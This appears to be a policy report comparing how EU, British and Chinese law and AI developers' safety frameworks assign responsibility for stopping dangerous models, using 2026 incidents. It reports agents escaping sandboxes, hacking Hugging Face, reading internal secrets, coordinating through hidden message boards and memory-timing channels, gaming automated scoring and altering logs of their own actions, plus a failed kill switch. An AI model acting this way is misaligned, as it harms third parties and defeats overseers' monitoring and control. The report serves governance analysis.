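An alarm from AISI would normally go to the secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, whose department runs it. If the danger were a cyberattack, it would also go to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The NCSC helps victims but cannot order a developer to do anything. It sorts incidents into six categories, and in the most serious, a national cyber emergency, ministers take charge through COBR, the government's emergency committee.

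COBR brings together ministers and officials from the relevant departments, and the prime minister or another senior minister usually chairs it in the most serious cases. It has no legal powers of its own, so the departments use theirs, and one of them leads the response. The technology department would be the natural choice if a model escaped its developer's control, but the health department might lead if the model had shut down hospitals. Early on, there may be no harm yet to indicate which department should lead. A worrying test result might therefore stay with AISI and the technology secretary, who has no deadline for acting on it.

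British ministers have a very broad power under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could, which might include ordering a data centre to disconnect a system. The need must be urgent, existing law must be inadequate, and the regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. The government did not use this power even during the COVID-19 pandemic, and it would be of little use against a model running on servers in another country.

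A British minister does pass all four parts of the test, but for company takeovers. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, anyone who wants to buy control of a company in one of 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, must tell the government first. The government can block the deal and has 30 working days to clear it or begin a full assessment. Buyers can challenge the result in court, and ministers report to Parliament every year. The minister therefore has a deadline for deciding on a foreign company's bid for a British AI laboratory, but no such deadline applies if the laboratory's model escapes.

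### China's four phases

China's Emergency Response Law divides disaster management into four phases. Officials try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, watch for danger and issue warnings, contain the harm and rescue people, and then rebuild and learn from what happened. Zhang and colleagues describe how the authorities have begun to apply this scheme to AI. In February 2025, a new National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the areas that need monitoring and prevention. Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for systems of technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response for AI.

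In September 2025 TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued a non-binding emergency guide for generative AI services. It sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommends that companies automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs.

No single office holds all four phases for AI. The division below is an approximate one, based on what each body already does.

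| Phase | Main task | Bodies with a part in it for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Assess models and prepare plans | Developers; TC260; the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which registers public AI services |
| Monitoring and early warning | Detect and announce danger | Developers; CNCERT, the national computer emergency team; the industry ministry's vulnerability database |
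| Response and rescue | Contain the harm | Developers; CAC; police; local governments, with the State Council (China's cabinet) for the gravest cases |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigate and revise plans | Developers and the authorities that led the response |

The general law does oblige officials to act. Once a local government declares a warning period, it must take listed measures, such as starting its emergency plan and having experts assess the danger. Superiors can discipline officials who fail to do so. The law therefore comes closer to meeting the third part of the test than most American rules do. But its graded warnings cover natural disasters, accidents and public health emergencies, and a model deceiving its developer does not obviously fit any of these categories.

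Under Chinese rules in force since November 2025, most network operators must report serious cyber incidents to the provincial cyberspace office within four hours. Operators of critical infrastructure must tell their authorities within one hour. Provincial offices must pass the most serious cases to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) within another hour. These rules cover attacks on networks, so, like the US cyber incident reporting law CIRCIA, they might not require a developer to report an AI agent that is out of control.

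Under China's Interim Measures of 2023, companies offering AI services that could influence public opinion must register them and pass a security assessment before release, and CAC can order a company to suspend a service that breaks the rules. The measures do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. As in Europe, the regulator may therefore have no power over a dangerous model that has not been released.

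### What remains undeveloped in China

Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's preparations for AI emergencies "remain underdeveloped". The assessments companies must pass mostly cover prohibited content, discrimination and ordinary security, rather than whether a model could help build a biological weapon or escape control. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require tests for such dangers and make developers state in advance which capabilities would trigger which safeguards. They also suggest dedicated channels between developers and the authorities. Three Chinese companies promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so. A survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of their risk evaluations.

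China's response to OpenClaw in early 2026 gives some idea of how the system works. Chinese companies and local governments had quickly adopted this open-source AI agent. CNCERT warned that it might misunderstand its user and delete important emails and data, and the industry ministry warned through its database that attackers could take it over. Central regulators acted on the warnings by restricting its use in government agencies and state-owned companies. But the case involved a public tool and ordinary software risks, and Zhang and colleagues do not report which office made the decision or whether it was required to act. The restrictions also covered organisations that the state already controls, as CISA's orders to federal agencies do in the United States.

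### How the three compare

| Instrument | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Power to stop or restrict a model | Duty to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Article 55 and the Code | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days | AI Office | Yes, in the EU market | None |
| EU: qualified alert | Panel suspects a concrete risk at EU level | None for the panel | AI Office | Yes, in the EU market | Within two weeks, launch measures or close the alert |
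| Britain: AISI's testing | Access that the developer grants | None | AISI | None | None |
| Britain: Civil Contingencies Act | Emergency that threatens serious damage | None | Nobody has to send ministers a warning | Yes, inside Britain | None |
| China: cyber reporting rules | Serious cyber incident | 1 to 4 hours for most | CAC's provincial offices, police or sector authorities | CAC can suspend public services under other rules | Must pass on the gravest cases |
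| China: Emergency Response Law | Government declares a warning period | Not fixed in days | The government concerned | Broad emergency powers | Yes, but its use for AI is unclear |

The EU comes closest to having a mandated decision-maker. The AI Office receives reports of serious incidents, the Commission can remove a model from a large market, and judges and members of the European Parliament can hold the Commission to account. The EU falls short mainly on the third part of the test, because the Commission has to decide by a set date only when the panel raises an alert. It may also fail the first two parts if the research exemption covers testing.

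Britain falls short on earlier parts. Nobody is legally required to tell AISI anything, and ministers could stop a model only by declaring an emergency. Britain does better on the fourth part, because ministers answer to Parliament for what they do and fail to do.

China may be the strongest of the three at acting on warnings, because the state can stop almost any company within its borders. It has the weakest public accountability, since officials answer to their superiors and the party. It is also the hardest to judge from outside. Xi Jinping or the State Council could order a laboratory to shut down a model, but no published rule names the office that must decide whether to ask them.

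The EU could go further by applying the two-week rule to providers' incident reports and requiring reasons whenever the AI Office closes a case. Under those rules, the Commission would have had to record a decision in August on the summer's attacks. But the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people, who might spend much of their time closing minor cases if every report needed a formal decision.

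## What AI developers' own policies promise, and what developers did

A frontier developer is usually the first to see signs of danger in its own model, and it can stop that model without asking a court or regulator. Since 2023 many developers have published frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model acquires them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

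Companies write these frameworks voluntarily and can revise them. California can penalise a large developer that breaks its published framework, but some developers keep a separate document for legal purposes, so a company that breaks a promise in its voluntary policy has not necessarily broken the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet California and EU requirements, only partly overlaps with its better-known Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also has a compliance document alongside its voluntary policy.

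### How each company decides

Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its specialists draft the report, which covers what the models can do, how the safeguards work, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify that risk. After other staff have commented, the draft goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They make the final decision on the report and on any development or release plans that depend on it, then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust their decision.

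Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust began with five members, and Anthropic designed it so that they would have no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an early account, describes a plan for the Trust to elect a majority of the board within four years. The Trust could then choose directors willing to overrule management. It has less power over individual decisions. The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous.

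The Trust can also ask for an outside review, and it approves the reviewers. Otherwise, Anthropic has to arrange a review only if the report covers a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information a safety researcher would consider important. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The public might therefore read their objections more than a month after the chief executive decided, and the comments do not bind the company.

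OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, defines two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches the Critical level needs such safeguards during development too. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the safeguards and can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protection. As OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains, the company's leadership makes the final decision.

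The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* names Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as the committee's chair. The committee and the full board can delay a release until the company has dealt with their safety concerns.

It is not clear how much longer this framework will apply. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting the document, much of which dates from 2023. As of 9 November, OpenAI's *Safety* page listed no replacement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July the company disbanded its preparedness team, which carries out the framework. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

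Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described its decision chain in less detail in the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework defines "critical capability levels", and the company tests whether a model is approaching one. If one is, internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan, but they have no deadline. If a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company aims to inform the appropriate government authorities.

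| Company | Who assesses the risk | Who decides | Deadline | Who can overrule the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own specialists | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | The board; the board and Trust must approve some reports in advance |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | None | The board |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Its own evaluators | Internal safety councils | None | Nobody outside Google |

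### What the frameworks lack

All three companies pass the first two parts of the four-part test for signals that arise in their own work. Staff must report test results to people who can stop a model without anyone's permission. Those people can no longer stop the model once it leaves the company's computers, for example when a thief copies the weights.

Anthropic comes closest to meeting the third part. Its executives must regularly state in public whether they believe the risks of their models are worth taking, which is similar to a self-imposed act-or-explain rule. But the schedule does not depend on when a signal arrives, so if a worrying result comes the day after one report, the next could be up to six months away. If Anthropic decides that a model it uses internally is significantly riskier than earlier ones, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, but the 30 days begin only when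 it reaches that conclusion.

The people who make decisions under these frameworks answer to their company's directors, who are closer to the company than a regulator or court would be. None of the frameworks gives an outsider the right to reverse a decision. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, includes both internal and external oversight among the features that companies describe, but external oversight can mean advice or an audit, without any power to stop a model.

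The frameworks also cover what a model can do more fully than what it has just done. Suppose the employee who finds commands to an outside machine in her logs works for Anthropic. She can anonymously report a breach of Anthropic's policy, and the company must investigate. But a model's escape from a badly configured test is not necessarily a breach, and if it isn't, the policy sets no deadline for deciding whether to continue the test.

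### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Later versions softened the details. Under the May 2025 version, if Anthropic found that a model needed stronger safeguards than it could introduce at once, it would promptly reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause.

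Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls a highly capable model. This means a model that could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that would help double the pace of AI progress.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
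- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither commitment applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is also when competition would put the most pressure on a company to keep going. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. It says that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and version 3.1 states more clearly that it is free to do so, according to its update history (Anthropic, 2026), but this does not oblige it to pause.

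In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. It had supported a laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. Governments had been slow to act, and some protections may be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a RAND report that found security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

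Anthropic's policy also argues that if one developer stopped while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen. Similarly, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind has said that its adoption of its own protocols may depend on what others do.

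Some people had relied on the earlier promise. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter recalls Anthropic employees repeatedly describing the policy as an explicit commitment that he should hold the company to. This is one person's memory of private conversations, but it matches what the company had published.

Anthropic's reasons seem plausible, and it deserves some credit for changing the promise openly instead of defining the higher levels so loosely that it could easily meet them. But ambiguous thresholds are also a reason to let someone else judge whether they have been crossed. Anthropic had so far introduced the stricter safeguards as a precaution in unclear cases. Under the new policy, the company decides whether to be equally cautious when doing so is much more burdensome.

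### What the companies stopped in 2026

Most of the pauses in 2026 followed control incidents or concerns about hacking. They particularly affected reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. In each case the company itself decided to pause, and news reports do not name any person or committee that gave the order.

| Company and date | Signal | What the company stopped | How long |
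|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 7 August | Tests suggested that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in hacking | Internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls | Until each project met the new standard; many were still waiting on 18 August |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face breach and the Astra results | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks; the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August |
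| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests | Outside hacking tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI, 20 September | A model in training got round internet restrictions | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October |
| OpenAI, reported 28 September | In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised limits | The public release planned for October | No release date announced by 18 November |

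In August, OpenAI isolated untrusted code more strictly, removed shared services that might be vulnerable and monitored more of what its models did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company said the work had caused significant costs and delays to its research. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that teams could not continue until they met the new requirements, and would wait "as long as it takes to get there".

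This pause was consistent with the Preparedness Framework, which requires OpenAI to have safeguards while it develops a Critical model. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that Astra projects stayed paused until staff had moved them to the more secure systems. OpenAI still began giving selected organisations access to the model on 3 September, two days after confirming in *Path to Astra* that it had reached the Critical level. The framework allows this if the safeguards are sufficient, but OpenAI judges whether they are.

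In late August Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company's policy did not require the pause, because neither of the two situations where it has promised to delay had arisen. This is some evidence that a company will stop without a binding commitment. It also means outsiders could not have used the policy to predict when Anthropic would pause or for how long.

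OpenAI held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, rather than a whole generation. Its safety page lists a system card (a document on a model's risks) for GPT-6.1 Terra, dated 26 October, and the company has also introduced GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI mentioned its decision on Astra again on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

### The alert of 20 September

In August OpenAI had also adopted something close to a deadline. Its monitoring system was to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert suggested that a model had probably crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams had another 30 minutes to show that the alert was false. If they couldn't, OpenAI expected them to pause the work. The rule covered all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol models.

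This rule does more than any of the published frameworks to make someone decide, because the work stops if nobody reaches a conclusion. It is stricter than SAC's order after June 1980 that its duty officer check the data before sending crews to their aircraft. The difference makes sense, since a false alarm at OpenAI wastes some computing time, whereas one at SAC might have alarmed the Soviet Union.

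On 20 September a research model stuck on a search task found a gap in the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to consult a public chatbot. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours, roughly five times as long as the August rule allowed for ruling out a false alarm. The run should have stopped automatically, and staff were confused when it did not. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes this failure as a failed kill switch.

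The harm seems to have been slight, since the chatbot did not identify the person the model was looking for. The case is useful because OpenAI responded late even though it had detected the problem, assigned someone to it and written a rule for it. A new legal duty would not have fixed the automatic stop, although a regulator might have insisted that the company test it.

OpenAI then extended the pause to training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). During the pause, it had its own models try to break out of its research systems. Some escaped from their virtual machines, and some passed information to one another by timing how quickly a processor's memory responded, according to Infobae's *OpenAI dejará de entrenar su IA con acceso a internet* (2026). OpenAI fixed the flaws it found and restarted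 on 1 October, a date cash.ch's *Nach Hacks* also gives.

On 23 October it announced that it would train frontier models on stored web pages instead of giving them live internet access. Anthropic had made a similar change about two weeks earlier. A Chinese news summary, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, reports that in November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works through the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams no longer need to build their own stopping mechanism. This should help with the kind of failure that occurred in September, but only if someone orders the stop.

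### Who could check

Nearly everything known about these pauses comes from the companies that made them. Outsiders cannot see whether a training run has stopped, or whether a company has defined "most capable models" narrowly enough to continue important work. A shelved public release is easier to verify because customers can see that the model isn't available, but they cannot see the test results that led to the decision.

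The companies have an interest in appearing careful, but some of their statements are credible because they are embarrassing, such as OpenAI's account of the two and a half hours. Even credible statements leave a biased record, because companies announce the pauses they make but rarely disclose that they considered a pause and decided against it. The record therefore cannot show how often a similar signal led to no action.

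OpenAI has begun to give outside evaluators more access. After the September pause, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examined the company's internal systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the evaluation, their staff can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers.

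These evaluators could tell the public if a company's account was wrong, which nobody outside could do reliably in August. But the announced terms give them access and no power to stop a run. OpenAI also chose them, and Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Thompson's conflict between independence and inside knowledge remains, although four organisations with different specialities are less likely than one to miss a problem.

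California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that a culture of putting growth before safety led to 80 incidents in which the company lost control of its models. No court has ruled on the allegations yet. The case could force OpenAI to produce documents and explain its decisions under oath, but only long after it made them.

### The case for leaving the decision to developers

Developers have the logs and the staff who understand them, and they can stop a model. On 20 September, a person was reviewing the alert within about 18 minutes. No government office receives such alerts directly, and even the 24-hour limits in the American state laws would have been far too long for this case. The European Commission's detailed questions took 14 weeks. Requiring an official to approve every pause would slow the response.

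The companies can also try things that would be difficult to write into law. OpenAI changed its monitoring rules, its network and its training method within about three months. A regulator writing detailed rules in July would probably have required a better sandbox (the isolated environment in which models run), but OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face breach that a sandbox alone was not enough.

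Events in 2026 give this argument some support. Both companies stopped valuable work, and OpenAI delayed its largest planned run while competitors were free to continue theirs. A simple view of commercial incentives would predict neither the stoppages nor the delay.

### The case against

The clearest objection is that a company can save money by continuing even when a pause would prevent more damage than it costs. Suppose a pause would cost a company $100 million and remove a 1 per cent chance of an accident that does $50 billion of damage. The pause would prevent $500 million of expected damage, five times its cost. But if the company would bear only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits, fines and lost customers, its own expected loss is $50 million, so it saves money by continuing. Pausing would be in its interest only if it expected to bear more than a fifth of the damage. These figures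 are invented, but in any accident that mainly hurts outsiders, the company bears only part of the damage.

Publicity reduces that difference, because a company in the news may lose customers and face new laws. Most of the 2026 pauses came after incidents that other organisations had noticed or that the companies were about to disclose. A near miss inside a laboratory would create much less pressure, so the pauses are weak evidence of how companies treat danger signals that nobody else knows about. The pause of 20 September is a partial exception, because the model consulted only a chatbot and OpenAI reported the incident itself, but the company was already under close scrutiny by then.

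Competition adds to the problem. Anthropic's explanation of its rewrite implies that a company cannot be trusted to pause alone in every case, even if its leaders want to, because rivals would overtake it. Unlike in the volunteer's dilemma, one volunteer may not be enough. If several developers will soon have the same dangerous capability, a company that pauses alone delays the danger only a little and may lose its position in the market.

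Developers also judge whether they have crossed their own thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but said that it was becoming harder to rule this out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. In July it clarified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, as long as the overall pace was steady or slowing. It did so because it wants the threshold to mark the point at which progress feeds on itself. But the same threshold determines when Anthropic must consider a delay and when it needs an outside review. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

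Anthropic and OpenAI have both said that outsiders should have a larger role. In its policy, Anthropic says it would be best for third parties to govern all the relevant developers, decide which of them must argue that their systems are safe, and judge whether those arguments are adequate. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It compares this with practice in aviation and nuclear power, but concedes that the arguments for AI cannot yet be as rigorous. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called in September for outside evaluators to work within AI companies, and the White House accord later that month included a promise of independent checks.

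Developers' calls for outside rules can be sincere and still serve the companies. A rule that binds everyone removes the disadvantage of being careful, but it may also burden smaller rivals, and Anthropic's policy suggests sparing them unnecessary costs. The calls are most useful as evidence about incentives, because people who would lose some freedom under such rules are saying that their own promises are not enough.

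The case for letting the company decide is stronger for stopping a model than for restarting it. Speed matters when an agent is already active, and a company can stop it before an official has read the report. There is usually more time before a restart, but the company is losing money every day and has the strongest reason to accept a weak safety argument. OpenAI judged its own protections sufficient on 1 October. On 23 October, when training had been running again for three weeks, METR and Redwood reported the vulnerabilities they had found.

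## Incident reports in 2026: who was told, when, and who acted

A company can pause a model only after somebody notices that something is wrong. In several incidents in 2026, developers took weeks or months to find out what their own agents had done, and then more time to tell the people affected, by which point the activity had often ended.

The time between an event and a response has three parts: the time until somebody who could respond finds out, the time until the victim or a government is told, and the time until whoever was told acts. A mandated decision-maker could shorten the second and third, but could do little about a signal that nobody had noticed.

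| Case | Event | Detection | Notice to those affected | Notice to government | Public disclosure | First official action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki (OpenAI) | Spring, for two months | Outside researchers found it; OpenAI's leaders knew weeks before they spoke | No date published | Report to the European Commission, date withheld | Early September | None when the Commission confirmed the report |
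| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Suspected way round safeguards, no date published | No date published | 12 June, to Anthropic | By 12 June | 12 June | 12 June: Commerce Department suspends foreign access |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September, in the same email | Late September | 15 September: the agency takes the portal offline |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI on 20 July | 20 or 21 July | European Commission, before OpenAI's disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | By 31 July: Commission in talks with OpenAI; late August: Alabama subpoena |
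| Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 7 October, in the same notice | After 8 October | Public criticism by the police |

### Warnings inside OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other organisations. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and that ran with fewer safeguards than the company's products. In many of its training runs and tests, OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and stay off the internet.

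OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first signs to May. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note for other agents in a shared system. Two weeks later, an agent reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour before the end of the month.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. On-call staff traced it to agents that were using the shared system as a message board, and decided that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the system failed under the agents' heavy use. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed the gaps it knew about and rebuilt the system, which happened to erase the messages. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

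The staff on call in June came close to being mandated decision-makers. They received an alert about the danger, had the power to stop the test, and reached a decision. But the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although the on-call staff had traced the alert to it eight days earlier. The leaders repaired a security fault without seeing that agents were cooperating in violation of the agents' instructions. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

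If OpenAI had been obliged to report the alert of 27 June at once to an outside office with 72 hours to rule on it, the office would have decided by 30 June, 11 days before the intrusion began. But it would have had the same facts as the staff on call, and might have agreed with them. A single person inside the company who knew about both the observation in May and the alert in June would have had a better chance of seeing the danger.

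### From intrusion to disclosure

The agents were active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and copied four private collections of code, according to Axios. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found the only customer content they had reached was five datasets apparently related to hacking tests.

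Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. Those agents had meanwhile turned to OpenAI's internal systems, where they read 956 stored secrets. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests. It connected the activity to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July and disclosed its part on 21 July.

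OpenAI took nine days from the start of the intrusion to discover that it was the source, and about one more to tell Hugging Face and the public. Hugging Face had already ended the attack on its own systems, so no official who heard on 20 July could have prevented it. But OpenAI had a record of agents misbehaving on its network, and Hugging Face had a record of an attack by an AI agent. If both had reported to one office, someone there might have compared the two accounts between 16 and 20 July, while the agents were still active inside OpenAI, and might have saved a little time.

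The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), filed in November, alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI's published account credits the discovery to its own alert. If California's version is correct, the company's monitoring did not discover the problem at all. No court has yet examined the two versions.

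### California's threshold

OpenAI told the public about the breach voluntarily. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office added that the law is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

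Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, reached a similar but less certain conclusion in July. Nobody had died or been injured, so only the category for deceptive behaviour could apply. They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, but could not tell from public information whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception arguably did not apply, because OpenAI's test measured hacking skill and did not invite an attack on a real company. They thought the required increase in catastrophic risk would be the hardest part to show, because the financial harm was limited and most gains in AI ability raise that risk to some extent.

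Sixteen days after the hearing, outside reviewers reported that the agents had altered records of their own actions. This makes deception easier to show, but whether catastrophic risk increased would still be in doubt, so the state's reading remains defensible. The sequence of events also shows a flaw in the law, because a developer has to know whether a model deceived it, and how much that matters, before it knows whether it must report. An inquiry prompted by the report might be the only way to find out.

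State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Wiener was running for Congress at the time of his comments and has an obvious interest in showing that he was right. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but after the breach it asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

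### What other officials did

The European Commission heard before the public did, but by little more than a day at most, because OpenAI identified its role on 20 July and published it on 21 July. On 31 July, Reuters quoted an official as saying that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally". The Commission sent its first information requests about four weeks later.

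American state officials mostly reacted to what they read. A group of 15 states demanded explanations from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026). The announcement describes the experimental model as "released" in July, but OpenAI had only been testing it. In late August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and other states asked it to preserve documents.

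California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sued on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI's disclosure. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) explains that the case relies on the state's general law against unfair business practices and also alleges a public nuisance. Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change how it works and pay civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. With two named defendants, the maximum would be $400,000 if a court counted each of 80 alleged losses of control as a single violation. A court could count violations differently, but an order to change its testing would probably affect OpenAI more than the penalties.

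NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that California also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigation. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that it has cooperated and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach in September. At the end of that month, Reuters reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The FTC investigation reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the breach cannot be the only reason for it. Mission Local wrote in September that members of Congress had asked OpenAI for key records "to little avail".

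None of these officials faced a deadline. An office with a duty to decide would probably have acted sooner than late August or November, but it would have had to rely on weaker evidence. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI said that the models had been trying to get the answers to their test (OpenAI, 2026). The outside reviewers corrected this five weeks later.

### What the outside reviewers could examine

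OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour and gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning. Their 91-page analysis came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. According to Forlini's summary of the findings, about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers before they attacked Hugging Face. They mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could make the answers look honestly earned.

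An official who had to decide in July would not have known this. Agents that go looking for an answer are a different problem from agents that falsify records to mislead whoever checks their work, and the two might call for different responses.

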